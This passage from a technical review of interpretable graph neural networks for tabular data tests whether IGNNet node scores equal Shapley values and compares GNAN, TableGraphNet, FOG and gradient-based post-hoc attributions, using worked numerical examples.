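after message passing, and that the output is 3·h₁, so node 2 has a readout weight of zero. For the case (0, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the output rises from 0 to 0.6. The node scores are 0.6 for node 1 and 0 for node 2. But x₁ is zero in both the case and the baseline, so it cannot have caused the rise. In terms of the original features the model is 2.4·x₁ + 0.6·x₂, and the Shapley values are 0 for x₁ and 0.6 for x₂. Both explanations add up to 0.6, and they give the credit to opposite features.

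Now let node 2 hold 0.2·x₁ + 0.8·x₂ and have a readout weight of 1. For the case (1, 2), with the baseline still at zero, the output consists of four parts:

| | From x₁ | From x₂ | Node score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 (weight 3) | 2.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Node 2 (weight 1) | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Shapley value | 2.6 | 2.8 | 5.4 |

The node scores are the row totals and the Shapley values are the column totals. Node 1 has twice the score of node 2, but x₂ contributes slightly more than x₁. In a linear network, the two explanations agree only if the amount each feature contributes through other nodes equals the amount other features contribute through its own node.

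A node without edges meets this condition even in a non-linear network. Its score depends only on its own feature, so the feature's Shapley value is the score for the record minus the score for the baseline. Most nodes in IGNNet's graph for Bank 32 nh are of this kind. If a group of features link only to one another, their scores minus their baseline scores add up to the group's combined Shapley value, though that total may be divided wrongly among the features.

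Subtracting the baseline score matters even for an isolated node. Node values never reach zero, so if the node's weight is non-zero, its raw score is non-zero even when its feature is at the baseline, where the Shapley value is zero. The raw score therefore never exactly equals the Shapley value.

### What six layers do to a node

Alkhatib and colleagues try to keep each node tied to its feature by using heavy self-loops. On average, these supply 70% to 90% of the weighted sum at a node, but that share applies to each layer separately.

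Consider two linked nodes. In each layer a node keeps a share a of its own value and takes the remaining 1 − a from its neighbour. After one layer, node 1 holds a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂. In the next layer it keeps the share a of that mixture and takes 1 − a of what node 2 holds, which by now includes some of x₁. The share of x₁ at node 1 is then a² + (1 − a)², or 0.82 for a = 0.9. After L layers it is

(1 + (2a − 1)ᴸ) / 2

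which gives these values:

| Self-loop share per layer | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 82% | 76% | 63% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 68% | 61% | 52% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 58% | 53% | 50% |

This calculation leaves out skip connections and non-linear functions. It illustrates the effect of depth and is not a measurement of a trained IGNNet.

At a = 0.7, the two nodes hold practically the same mixture after six layers. If x₁ is 1, x₂ is 0 and both readout weights are 1, the node scores are 0.502 and 0.498. The Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ against a baseline of zero are 1 and 0.

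A node with more neighbours keeps less of its own feature. For ten nodes that all link to one another with equal weights, the same calculation leaves a node with 54% of its own feature after six layers at a = 0.9, and with 18% at a = 0.7. Information moves only one step per layer, and *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) uses this limit to compute exact Shapley values for graph networks. In a well-connected graph, however, six layers are enough for information to travel between most nodes.

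IGNNet's four skip connections slow the mixing because they carry forward less mixed representations. Suppose each one averages a layer's input and output, and the other two layers work as before. For two linked nodes, the share of a node's value that comes from its own feature after six layers rises from 63% to 71% at a = 0.9, and from 50% to 52% at a = 0.7. A skip connection from the initial values to the readout would preserve more. No skip connection can remove information that has already arrived from other features, and one that starts after the second layer carries values that are already mixed.

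The learned, non-linear parts of the network can make this mixing matter more or less. A neighbour's small message might affect a node only when it lifts the sum past a threshold, or it might have almost no effect. Whether a trained network uses the mixing therefore has to be tested experimentally. The ablations indicate that it does on Madelon.

The mixing also distorts node scores less on typical records than one would expect from these shares. IGNNet's edges join correlated features, so neighbours usually have similar values. In the two-node example, if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, both node scores and both Shapley values are 1, however much the nodes have exchanged. Errors appear when correlated features have dissimilar values, as in a patient with high blood pressure and an unusually low weight. Users may well want explanations most for such records.

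Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge that each node can store information about its own feature and about features correlated with it. This description of the model is accurate, but it is hard to reconcile with reading each score as one feature's exact contribution.

### The published examples as exact tests

The three worked examples in the IGNNet and IGNH papers, two of which the previous section described, allow a small but exact test. Each example changes only one feature of one record. If the original record serves as the baseline, the unchanged features have Shapley values of zero, and the changed feature's Shapley value is the whole change in log-odds. This calculation requires no sampling and no assumption about how the network works. If the node scores belong to their features, the whole change should appear in the changed feature's own score.

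The papers give probabilities and node scores. Converting the probabilities to log-odds gives the totals in this table, which are not in the papers:

| Example | Change | Change in total | In the feature's own score | In all other scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (IGNNet) | Capital gain, 2,885 to 6,000 | +2.84 | +2.85 | −0.01 |
| Churn (IGNNet) | Day charge, 44.56 to 35.39 | −1.12 | −0.34 | −0.78 |
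| Numerai 28.6 (IGNH) | Attribute 10, to zero | −0.09 | −0.09 | 0.00 |

The Adult example agrees with the claim. The difference of 0.01 is within rounding, so the other scores together did not change noticeably, though individual changes could have cancelled out. Capital gain may be a node without edges, which would behave this way. Adult's graph is sparse, with 89 edges among 105 nodes, and some of those edges only join categories of the same column.

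The Numerai example also agrees, and its graph is much denser. In IGNNet's version, 105 of the 210 possible pairs have an edge, and with this many rows IGNH's significance test would keep all of them. However, the numbers are small and the published probability of 0.52 has only two decimals, so rounding could hide a change of up to 0.03 in the other scores, about a third of the total.

The result was different on Churn, a table of telephone customers. Alkhatib and colleagues lowered one customer's total day charge by one standard deviation, and the predicted probability of leaving fell from 0.565 to 0.297, a drop of 1.12 in log-odds. The score for day charge fell from 1.06 to 0.72, which accounts for only 30% of that drop. The score for total day minutes fell further, from 0.99 to 0.50, although the minutes had not changed. The remaining 0.29 must come from the scores of other nodes.

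The original bar chart would have misled a user about how much the day charge mattered. A node score cannot change sign, so the day-charge score of 1.06 could fall no further than zero. A user who took that score for the charge's whole contribution would conclude that changing the charge could lower the log-odds by at most 1.06, but a change of one standard deviation lowered them by 1.12.

Alkhatib and colleagues attribute the shift in both scores to the correlation between the two columns, which exceeds 0.99. They think the explanation reflects the interaction between features. This is plausible, since the charge presumably follows from the minutes, so a customer with a lower charge and the same minutes may be impossible. Conditional Shapley values would also give two near-duplicates nearly equal credit, as the original scores of 1.06 and 0.99 do.

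But the resemblance to conditional Shapley values is loose. The amount of credit that moves between two nodes depends on the self-loop weight, which the user sets by hand, and on how the network has learned to use the messages. Training does not push that amount towards the conditional value. A user who asks, as Alkhatib and colleagues did, what the model would do if only the charge were lower needs to know the charge's effect on the model's output. The charge's node score gives less than a third of that effect.

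The three records show that a node's score can include nearly all of its feature's effect or less than a third of it, and that the bar chart looks the same in both cases. Three records are too few to tell how often either pattern occurs.

### The comparison with KernelSHAP

The main evidence for the claim comes from a larger experiment. Alkhatib and colleagues reason that KernelSHAP approaches the true Shapley values as it samples more groups of features. If the node scores equal the Shapley values, KernelSHAP's estimates should get closer to the node scores as sampling continues. They drew 500 random test rows from each of 35 datasets, ran KernelSHAP on the trained IGNNet, and compared its estimates with the node scores after every round of sampling. Alkhatib and Boström repeated the experiment for IGNH on 30 datasets, again with 500 rows from each.

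Both experiments used two measures. Cosine similarity treats the two explanations as arrows and measures whether they point the same way:

cos(s, φ) = Σᵢ sᵢφᵢ / ( √Σᵢ sᵢ² · √Σᵢ φᵢ² )

Here, s is the vector of node scores and φ is the vector of Shapley values. Their cosine similarity is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Spearman's rank correlation compares only how the two vectors rank the features.

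Similarity generally rose across the datasets on both measures. Alkhatib and colleagues conclude that this convergence "clearly indicates" that the scores align with the true Shapley values. Both papers base their conclusion on the rise, and both show the similarities as curves without giving final values. But similarity would also rise if the scores and the Shapley values were merely related.

KernelSHAP's early estimates consist of the Shapley values plus sampling noise. The noise has nothing to do with the node scores, so it makes the estimates less similar to them, just as it makes them less similar to anything else. As the noise shrinks, the similarity rises to whatever it really is. If the true cosine similarity is c, and the noise is r times as long as the vector of Shapley values and at right angles to it and to the node scores, the measured similarity is

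c / √(1 + r²)

A true similarity of 0.6 therefore appears as 0.6/√2 = 0.42 when noise and signal are equally large. Calculated values for other cases are:

| Noise relative to signal | True similarity 1 | True similarity 0.6 | True similarity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All three curves rise in the same proportion but flatten out at different levels. If the scores were unrelated to the Shapley values, the similarity would stay near zero, and if they pointed the opposite way, it would fall. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the scores and the Shapley values generally agree in direction. Many explanations have not passed even this test on so many datasets. But the same rise could occur for attributions from a different model, such as a logistic regression trained on the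 same table, because two reasonable models usually agree on many of the important features.

Even a curve that flattened out at exactly 1 would not show that the scores equal the Shapley values. If the Shapley values are 1, 2 and 3 and the node scores are 2, 4 and 6, cosine similarity and rank correlation are both 1, although every score is twice the Shapley value. Cosine similarity can also be high when the scores put the features in the wrong order. In the table of row and column totals above, node scores of 3.6 and 1.8 and Shapley values of 2.6 and 2.8 have a cosine similarity of 0.94, but they rank the two features in opposite orders.

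Interpreting the final levels also requires knowing the baseline and whether KernelSHAP explained the log-odds or the probability, but the IGNNet and IGNH papers specify neither. Node scores add up on the log-odds scale, so they cannot in general match Shapley values that add up to a difference in probability. For this reason, Muschalik and colleagues compute their values from the network's output before it becomes a probability.

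The group's later experiments with ViaSHAP were stricter. Alkhatib and colleagues ran KernelSHAP until it converged, used the result as the ground truth, and tabulated the final similarities for 25 datasets. They also added the coefficient of determination, R², which compares sizes as well as directions:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ(φᵢ − sᵢ)² / Σᵢ(φᵢ − φ̄)²

where φ̄ is the mean of the Shapley values. For the doubled scores in the example above, R² is 1 − 14/2 = −6, which makes the mismatch obvious. In the same experiments, removing the link function made ViaSHAP's values significantly more accurate, so the choice of scale can matter in practice. The ViaSHAP paper does not apply this stricter test to IGNNet or IGNH. It does remark that explanations from such networks lack guarantees of fidelity.

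### What the scores do offer

These scores have some advantages whether or not they are Shapley values. Together, they account for all of the log-odds except the bias. They contain no sampling noise, whereas two runs of KernelSHAP on the same record can differ. They also need no extra computation, which Alkhatib gives in the thesis as a main reason for building such models.

The scores are also accurate for the last step of the computation. Setting the day-minutes node to zero just before the final sum would lower the log-odds by exactly its score. A developer can therefore use the scores directly to find which node drives a strange prediction. However, the customer in the example can change only the charge or the minutes, not the contents of a node.

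A designer can reduce the gap without retraining by subtracting the baseline scores and showing a single bar for any group of features that link only to one another. That bar would not be much use, though, if the group covered most of the table.

### An exact check

KernelSHAP is unnecessary for small tables, because the exact Shapley formula is affordable. The reduced network for the 65-year-old smoker in the previous section shows how such a check works. As the baseline, take a 50-year-old non-smoker with a blood pressure of 130. There are three original features, so there are 2³ = 8 ways to combine the smoker's values with the baseline's. The two smoking nodes always change together. Running the network on each combination gives these log-odds:

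| Values taken from the smoker | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| None | −1.77 |
| Age | −1.34 |
| Blood pressure | −1.44 |
| Smoking | −0.27 |
| Age and blood pressure | −1.00 |
| Age and smoking | 0.17 |
| Blood pressure and smoking | 0.09 |
| All | 0.53 |

Age adds 0.43 when it arrives first and 0.44 when it arrives after one or both of the others, so its Shapley value is 0.44. The same procedure for the other two features completes the comparison:

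| | Age | Blood pressure | Smoking | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node score | 1.29 | 1.07 | 0.67 | 3.03 |
| Node score minus baseline score | 0.43 | 0.56 | 1.31 | 2.30 |
| Shapley value | 0.44 | 0.34 | 1.52 | 2.30 |

Smoking ranks last for this patient by raw node score, but its Shapley value is more than three times as large as any other feature's. Using the baseline scores removes most of this discrepancy, which confirms that this part comes from the sigmoid and not from the edges. The rest comes from mixing between nodes. Smoking raises the value at the blood-pressure node, so that node's score is 0.22 higher than blood pressure's Shapley value, and almost all of that excess should have been credited to smoking. After a single layer, about 10% of the total is credited to the wrong feature.

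This example also shows why direction is a weak criterion. The raw node scores have a cosine similarity of 0.67 to the Shapley values, and a KernelSHAP curve for this patient would end at that level. After the subtraction, the similarity is 0.98, but age and blood pressure are still in the wrong order.

Running the same check on a real, trained IGNNet would answer most of the question. Four of the datasets in the IGNNet experiments (Delta Ailerons, Mozilla4, Phonemes and Pollen) have only five features. With a fixed baseline, such as the average training row, each test row needs 2⁵ = 32 evaluations, or about 157,000 for the 4,917 rows in the four test sets. Alkhatib and colleagues measured about 4 milliseconds per record, so the check would take roughly eleven minutes on a laptop.

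The tester should use the log-odds, subtract the baseline scores from the node scores, and compare the two sets of values feature by feature. Both sets then have the same sum, so any difference means that some credit has gone to the wrong feature. Half the sum of the absolute differences is the amount misplaced, such as the 0.22 for the smoker. It also makes sense to repeat the check with a second baseline and to examine separately the rows where correlated features have dissimilar values, since the errors should be largest there.

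However, these four datasets would be an easy test. Mozilla4's graph has only one edge, so three of its five features are unconnected and must pass. Phonemes has two edges and Delta Ailerons has three. Pollen has five, but its model does no better than guessing, so there is little to explain.

Abalone would be a much harder test. One-hot encoding turns its eight features into ten nodes, and every node links to every other. Computing Shapley values for the 835 test rows would take 256 evaluations per row, or about 13 minutes in total. IGNNet reaches an AUC of 0.881 on this dataset, so its predictions are worth explaining. Mixing would be a minor concern in practice if the node scores matched the Shapley values. If they differed as much as in the Churn example, users would have to read each score as describing a neighbourhood in the graph rather than the feature it is labelled with.

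## Other graph models with built-in explanations

IGNNet mixes the features through message passing before it scores them. Three other designs build the explanation into the model differently. Graph Neural Additive Networks keep the features separate throughout, TableGraphNet combines them in pairs, and FOG learns how important each feature is for each record.

### Graph Neural Additive Networks

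Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach (2024), in *The Intelligible and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks*, extended generalised additive models to graphs by adding a curve for distance to the usual curve for each feature. Their model, GNAN, can work on a row graph. The distance between two rows is the number of edges on the shortest path between them. Feature k contributes this amount to the prediction for row i:

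hᵢₖ = Σⱼ (1 / nᵢⱼ) · ρ( 1 / (1 + dᵢⱼ) ) · fₖ(xⱼₖ)

The sum runs over all rows j, including row i itself. dᵢⱼ is the distance between rows i and j, nᵢⱼ is the number of rows at that distance from row i, fₖ is the curve for feature k, and ρ is the curve for distance. The input to ρ is 1 for row i itself, 1/2 for a direct neighbour and 0 for a row that no path connects to row i. For a yes-or-no target, the contributions of all features add up to the log-odds. Each curve is a small neural network that takes a single number as input, so a user can plot the whole model.

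Take the five borrowers from the loan table and the nearest-neighbour graph with edges 1–4, 2–4 and 3–5. Suppose that age is the only feature and that training has produced the curve f(age) = (40 − age)/10. Let ρ be 1 for the row itself, 0.5 for neighbours, 0.2 at distance two and 0.1 for unreachable rows. Row 4 has two neighbours, so each gets half of 0.5, and its two unreachable rows each get half of 0.1. The age contribution for row 4 is then

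1 × 0.4 + 0.25 × (−0.9) + 0.25 × 1.1 + 0.05 × 1.0 + 0.05 × 1.4 = 0.57

and the predicted probability of late repayment is 0.64. A second feature adds a second set of terms with the same weights. If the curve for the amount is 0.4 at 2,000 and −0.2 at 1,500, the log-odds for row 4 split like this:

| Source row | Weight | From age | From amount | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (itself) | 1 | 0.400 | 0.40 | 0.800 |
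| 1 (neighbour) | 0.25 | −0.225 | 0.10 | −0.125 |
| 2 (neighbour) | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.10 | 0.375 |
| 3 (no path) | 0.05 | 0.050 | −0.01 | 0.040 |
| 5 (no path) | 0.05 | 0.070 | −0.01 | 0.060 |
| Total | | 0.570 | 0.58 | 1.150 |

The bottom row splits the prediction by feature, and the last column splits it by source row. Each cell depends on one value in one row. If borrower 4 were 30 instead of 36, the cell for the borrower's own age would rise from 0.4 to 1.0, the log-odds would rise by exactly 0.6, and no other cell would change as long as the edges stayed the same. The Shapley value of a single input value is therefore its cell minus that cell's value at the baseline, which can be computed without sampling. The feature total of 0.57 doesn't measure the effect of the borrower's own age alone, because 0.17 of it comes from other people's ages.

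The feature totals also depend on each curve's baseline. Raising the age curve by 1 everywhere and lowering the amount curve by 1 leaves every prediction unchanged, but the two totals become 2.17 and −1.02. Subtracting each curve's average over the training rows removes this ambiguity. Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) point out a similar problem with scale in *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions*. Doubling all the feature curves and halving ρ gives the same model, and so does flipping the signs of both. A rising age curve therefore means "higher risk" only where ρ is positive. The heat maps in the GNAN paper avoid this problem because they show the product of the feature curve and ρ at each distance.

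### How accurate GNAN is

Most of GNAN's tests used molecules and citation networks. The dataset closest to a table is Tolokers, which describes 11,758 workers on a crowdsourcing platform by nine features and links any two who worked on the same task. The model must predict which workers the platform banned. GNAN reached an AUC of 0.845, and the best of six other graph networks reached 0.838, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. GNAN came first or second in nine of the 13 tests, and Bechler-Speicher and colleagues concluded that a model can be intelligible without losing much accuracy.

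Later comparisons are less favourable to GNAN. On NCI1, a set of chemical compounds, Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.651 for GNAN and between 0.807 and 0.868 for three opaque graph networks, but GNAN beat all three on a protein dataset. *Interpretable and Parameter Efficient Graph Neural Additive Models with Random Fourier Features* (Reddy, Saketh and Chandran, 2025) also reports lower accuracies for GNAN than the original paper, such as 75.1% instead of 86.9% on the citation network PubMed. Some of that gap probably comes from a different test set-up, since the standard networks scored lower on PubMed too.

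In the same experiments, GNAN was 10 to 27 percentage points more accurate on three citation networks than an additive neural network that ignored the links. But citations are real links that the features do not contain. A row graph built from the features themselves may improve accuracy much less, since constructed edges helped little on the medical tables of Mueller and colleagues.

### What is lost without interactions

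Since GNAN adds up its feature curves, a larger loan changes the log-odds by the same amount whatever the borrower's age. The model therefore cannot represent large loans being risky only for young borrowers, and it fails on exclusive-or for the reason given for IGNNet's unconnected features. It also cannot combine a row's value with its neighbours' values non-linearly. For example, it can subtract the neighbours' average loan amount from the borrower's own, but it cannot treat a large difference in either direction as suspicious. Leaving out interactions often makes additive models worse in practice. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, found that adding well-chosen interactions consistently improved such models.

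GNAN also uses little of the graph's structure. A borrower with two neighbours gets the same prediction whether or not those two are linked to each other, because that link does not change any distance from the borrower. GNAN divides by the number of rows at each distance, which loses the count, as averaging messages does. It could therefore learn whether a card number is unique but not how often it occurs. When Bechler-Speicher and colleagues left out the division, the loss became much larger and accuracy fell within the fixed training time.

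### Extensions of GNAN

*SuperMAN* (Bechler-Speicher, Zerio and colleagues, 2025) lets the designer group several features under a joint function. If age and loan amount are grouped, the model can learn that large loans are risky for young borrowers, but it then gives only one number for the pair. The designer therefore chooses in advance where the explanation loses detail. The paper proves that grouping strictly increases the range of functions the model can represent.

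One of its tests used blood-test histories from Denmark to predict Crohn's disease in 8,567 people who were later diagnosed and an equal number of controls. Each of 17 blood markers forms its own graph, in which the nodes are measurements and the distance between them is the time elapsed. Replacing the grouped functions with plain GNAN lowered the area under the precision–recall curve by 4.4% (± 2.9), so grouping helped modestly on this task.

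Reddy and colleagues designed a smaller model that combines each feature's values over nearby nodes and then applies the curve to the result. With 100 features, it needs about 168 times fewer parameters than GNAN. The split by feature remains exact, but the split by source row does not. Suppose the model averages a row's value of 1 with a neighbour's value of 3 and the curve squares the average, giving a contribution of 2² = 4. With the other value set to zero, the row alone would give 0.25 and the neighbour alone 2.25. The remaining 1.5 cannot be assigned to either one alone. Reddy and colleagues list the missing interactions between features as a limitation of their model too.

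AMIGA, proposed by Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues, replaces distance with counts of small recurring patterns, such as triangles, around each node. Its prediction is the sum of an effect of the node's features, an effect of the patterns, and a product of the two, all centred on training averages. Features still cannot interact with each other. AMIGA did better than GNAN on eight of ten benchmarks, but opaque networks outperformed it on most of the real-world ones.

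AMIGA's node scores also identified the relevant nodes much better than GNAN's in two artificial tasks where the right answer was known, with AUCs of 0.99 and 1.00 against 0.71 and 0.45. This is weak evidence about GNAN's faithfulness, because GNAN had not learned the tasks and a faithful explanation should reflect that failure. On one task, its average error was 372, compared with 4.2 for AMIGA.

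Part of the difference may also come from how GNAN's credit was assigned. Suppose two linked nodes, u and v, have feature contributions of 1 and 0, and each node gives weight 1 to itself and 0.5 to its neighbour. If the explanation credits the node that receives a contribution, u gets 1 and v gets 0.5. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues criticise GNAN for giving credit to a node like v, which contributed nothing. If the explanation credits the source, as in the loan table, u gets 1.5 and v gets 0. The original GNAN paper gives a formula for the source's influence, whereas *SuperMAN* credits the receiver, so users of either model should check which version a chart shows.

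### TableGraphNet

TableGraphNet is older than the other models with built-in explanations and uses a feature graph. Terejanu, Chowdhury and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep Modeling of Tabular Data using TableGraphNet*, took the idea from chemistry, where some models compute a molecule's energy as a sum of contributions from its atoms, each derived from the distances to the other atoms. In TableGraphNet the features play the part of the atoms, and the distances are learned. The model handles each record in four steps:

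1. A small network takes the identities and values of two features, k and l, and outputs a number eₖₗ, the "distance" from k to l. It does this for every ordered pair, and eₖₗ need not equal eₗₖ. Several such networks produce several graphs for the same record.
2. For each feature, the model adds up the outgoing edges in each graph, aₖ = Σₗ eₖₗ.
3. A second set of networks, shared by all features, turns these sums into the feature's contribution.
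4. The prediction is the sum of all contributions plus a learned constant.

The contributions add up exactly, but each also depends on other features, because the edge from B to A takes A's value as an input. Suppose a record has A = 1 and B = 2, each feature's edge to itself equals its value, and the edges A→B and B→A both equal A × B. If the second network passes the sums on unchanged, A contributes 1 + 2 = 3 and B contributes 2 + 2 = 4. When A rises to 3, B's contribution rises to 2 + 6 = 8, although B has not changed.

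Some of that change is legitimate, since the two features have a joint effect that the model has to credit somewhere, but the prediction does not determine how to divide the credit. If the edge A→B were 2 × A × B and the edge B→A were zero, every prediction would stay the same, but the contributions for the original record would be 5 and 2 instead of 3 and 4. With zero as the baseline, the Shapley values are 3 and 4, but training on the prediction error alone does not favor that division.

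Terejanu and colleagues compared TableGraphNet with an ordinary dense neural network and with a variant that uses fixed distances (the absolute difference between two values) and a richer set of node features. The figures are means over five runs. Regression is scored by root mean squared error, where lower is better, and classification by AUC:

| Dataset | Rows | Dense network | TableGraphNet | Fixed distances |
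|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Regression (error)** | | | | |
| Boston Housing | 506 | 3.34 | 3.29 | 4.52 |
| Concrete Strength | 1,030 | 5.89 | 4.93 | 8.48 |
| Energy Efficiency | 768 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 2.73 |
| Kin8nm | 8,192 | 2.16 | 2.02 | 2.14 |
| Naval Propulsion | 11,934 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Power Plant | 9,568 | 4.16 | 3.99 | 4.78 |
| Red wine quality | 1,599 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Yacht Hydrodynamics | 308 | 4.61 | 1.00 | 8.85 |
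| **Classification (AUC)** | | | | |
| Kin8nm | 8,192 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Red wine quality | 1,599 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| White wine quality | 4,898 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

TableGraphNet roughly matches the dense network, with a large gain on the yacht data and clear losses on Naval Propulsion and white wine. Learning the distances usually helps. But none of these tables has more than 16 features, two of the classification datasets also appear among the regression ones, and the comparison includes no boosted trees. The results therefore show that a model can provide this kind of explanation without losing accuracy relative to a plain neural network, which is a weak baseline for tables.

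Terejanu and colleagues wanted the contributions to meet the three conditions that uniquely define Shapley values. The first, that the contributions add up to the prediction, holds by construction. The second is that a missing feature gets no credit. To meet it, the model sets the inputs to that feature's outgoing edges to zero and uses networks without constant terms, so zero inputs produce zero outputs. This also lets the model handle tables with missing values without filling them in. The design does not guarantee the third condition, consistency, under which a feature that matters more never gets less credit.

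The consistency test used images of handwritten digits, with the 64 pixels as features. Each check compares the outputs for two digits. If removing a pixel lowers one output more than the other, the pixel's contribution to that output should also be larger. Contributions unrelated to the model would pass about half of these checks.

| Training | Edges added up at each node | Checks passed | Accuracy |
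|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 100 epochs | Outgoing and incoming | 65.7% | 92.7% |
| Ordinary, 100 epochs | Outgoing | 86.0% | 94.3% |
| With missing features, 100 epochs | Outgoing | 91.1% | 92.7% |
| With missing features, 1,000 epochs | Outgoing | 96.4% | 94.4% |

In the last two rows, training randomly marked features as missing with probability one half. This made the contributions much more consistent without reducing accuracy. The improved consistency is evidence of faithfulness, because the checks compare the contributions with how the model behaves when a pixel is removed. However, the 3,104,640 checks included only one per image, pixel and ordered pair of digits, while the condition covers every possible combination of missing pixels.

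The good results also came from a different configuration than the regression tests. The regression models used both outgoing and incoming edges, which passed only 65.7% of the checks on digits. Incoming edges also weaken the second condition, since edges from other features can still reach a missing feature and give it credit. Anyone who wants TableGraphNet for its explanations would do better to use only outgoing edges, train with missing features, and then measure the accuracy again.

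### FOG

The importance values that FOG learns for its feature graphs differ from record to record, so income might matter most for one loan applicant and age for another. Tsou and colleagues report state-of-the-art predictions on real and synthetic datasets, and say the varying importance patterns help the model capture interactions between records.

If the patterns help the model capture these interactions, the importance values presumably affect the prediction. The paper's abstract does not specify how, and the meaning of the values depends on this. If each importance multiplies its feature before further layers process the result, it only scales the feature. A feature with an importance of 0.8 can then still contribute nothing, because its value is zero or because later layers give it no weight. The products of importance and value would be contributions in the sense used for GNAN and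 TableGraphNet only if the model summed them and applied nothing afterwards except a link function.

The evidence for FOG's explanations is that it identifies the key features accurately and that its importance values agree closely with those from tree-based models. Neither result establishes that the explanations are faithful to the model, since different models often agree on which features are important. If FOG relies on a column that the trees ignore, a faithful explanation would have to differ from theirs. Tree importances are also usually a single ranking for the whole table, so agreement with them does not show that a pattern for one record is right. Recovering the key features of synthetic data is stronger evidence, though it mainly shows that the importance values match the data.

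### Whether one feature's contribution depends on another

The three designs differ in whether changing feature A in one record, while the rest of the table stays the same, can change the reported contribution of feature B.

| Model | What B's reported contribution depends on | Can it change with A? |
|---|---|---|
| GNAN, edges independent of A | B's values in all rows, and the distances between rows | No |
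| GNAN, edges built from A | The same, but A affects the distances | Yes |
| TableGraphNet | B's edges to every feature, including A | Yes |
| FOG | A learned importance pattern for the record | Probably |

If changing A never changes B's contribution, users can read B's effect from its curve without knowing the rest of the record. If it does, that is not necessarily a fault, because the two features may have a joint effect. In the model 2·x₁ + x₁·x₂ from the first section, for example, such an effect raises the Shapley value of x₂ from 0.5 to 1.5 when x₁ rises from 1 to 3. For TableGraphNet, as for IGNNet, the question is whether a change in B's contribution reflects a joint effect or only the way the network happened to divide the credit. The original contributions do not show how changing A would affect the prediction, but users can find out by running the model again.

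GNAN does not let features interact, but this property is easily lost on tabular data, because someone has to construct the edges and may use the model's features to do so. In the loan example, the nearest-neighbour rule uses the amount. If borrower 4 asks for 1,500 instead of 2,000, the rule links that borrower to row 3 instead of rows 1 and 2, row 5 moves to distance two, and rows 1 and 2 become unreachable. The contribution of age then rises from 0.57 to 1.19, although nobody's age has changed. The plots do not show this interaction, because the curves for age and amount still look separate. A designer can prevent it by building the edges from columns that are not among the model's features, such as employer or branch office.

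## Explaining a trained graph model after the fact

Many graph networks for tables, including TabGNN and the random-forest networks, output a prediction without explaining it, so explaining them takes a post-hoc method. In PyG, a widely used software library for graph networks, such an explanation consists of one score for every input value at every node and one score for every edge (Fey, Sunil and colleagues, 2025, *PyG 2.0*).

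In a feature graph for one patient, the explanation gives a score for each column and each pair of linked columns. In a row graph of 5,000 patients with 20 columns, the explanation of one patient's prediction is a table of 100,000 scores. Most are zero, because a two-layer network uses only rows up to two steps away. The rest include scores for other patients' values, which never appear in an explanation of a row-local model.

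### Whose income?

Suppose that a row-graph network computes the score of borrower r from the incomes of r and two neighbours, s and t:

0.5·x_r + 0.25·x_s + 0.25·x_t

Incomes run from 0 (low) to 1 (high). Borrower r has an income of 0, and both neighbours have 1. The score of 0.5 comes entirely from the neighbours. A chart that adds up the contributions by column would show "income: 0.5", which the borrower would naturally take to mean their own income, even though it contributed nothing. An explanation of a row graph therefore has to list each row's contribution separately, with 0 for r's income and 0.25 for each neighbour's.

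These numbers assume a baseline of zero. If the baseline is instead the average income, say 0.4, r's own income contributes 0.5 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.2, and each neighbour contributes 0.25 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.15. The total is 0.1, which is the difference between r's score and that of a borrower who, like all their neighbours, has an average income. With this baseline, r's low income lowers the score, whereas with a baseline of zero it contributed nothing.

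The effect of a neighbour also depends on how the analyst removes it:

| Change | New score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Set x_s to 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Delete the edge from s, leave the other weights alone | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Delete the edge, rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Delete the edge, keep r's own weight at 0.5 and give the rest to t | 0.50 | 0 |

Setting x_s to 0 shows what the score would be if s had a low income. Deleting the edge shows what the score would be if s were not a neighbour, and the result depends on how the network weights the remaining neighbours. In the last case, the network averages the neighbours separately from the row's own value, so t takes the place of s. PyG's edge masks multiply the messages, so in a network that adds up messages with precomputed weights, a mask of zero gives the second line of the table, even if deleting the edge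 from the data would give the third.

### Gradients times inputs

The gradient of the output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly. A network can compute the gradients for all its inputs in a single backward pass. Multiplying each gradient by the input's value gives the attribution

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

For borrower r, this gives 0, 0.25 and 0.25. To score edges the same way, the software multiplies every message by a factor of 1 and takes the gradient with respect to that factor. The edge from s gets 0.25, which is exactly the drop caused by removing its message.

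The match is exact because this network is linear. For the model 2·x₁ + x₁·x₂ from the first section, with both inputs equal to 1, the gradients are 3 and 1. The attributions add up to 4, but the output is 3, because the method counts the joint effect of the two features twice. Gradients can also miss an effect. If a score equals x_s + x_t but is capped at 1, and both values are 1, a small change in either value leaves the score at 1. Both gradients are therefore zero, even though the whole score comes from these two neighbours.

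The sigmoid causes a milder form of this problem. At log-odds of 5, the predicted probability is 0.993 and the sigmoid's slope is 0.007, so every attribution for the probability is tiny. Explaining the log-odds is usually better.

### Integrated gradients

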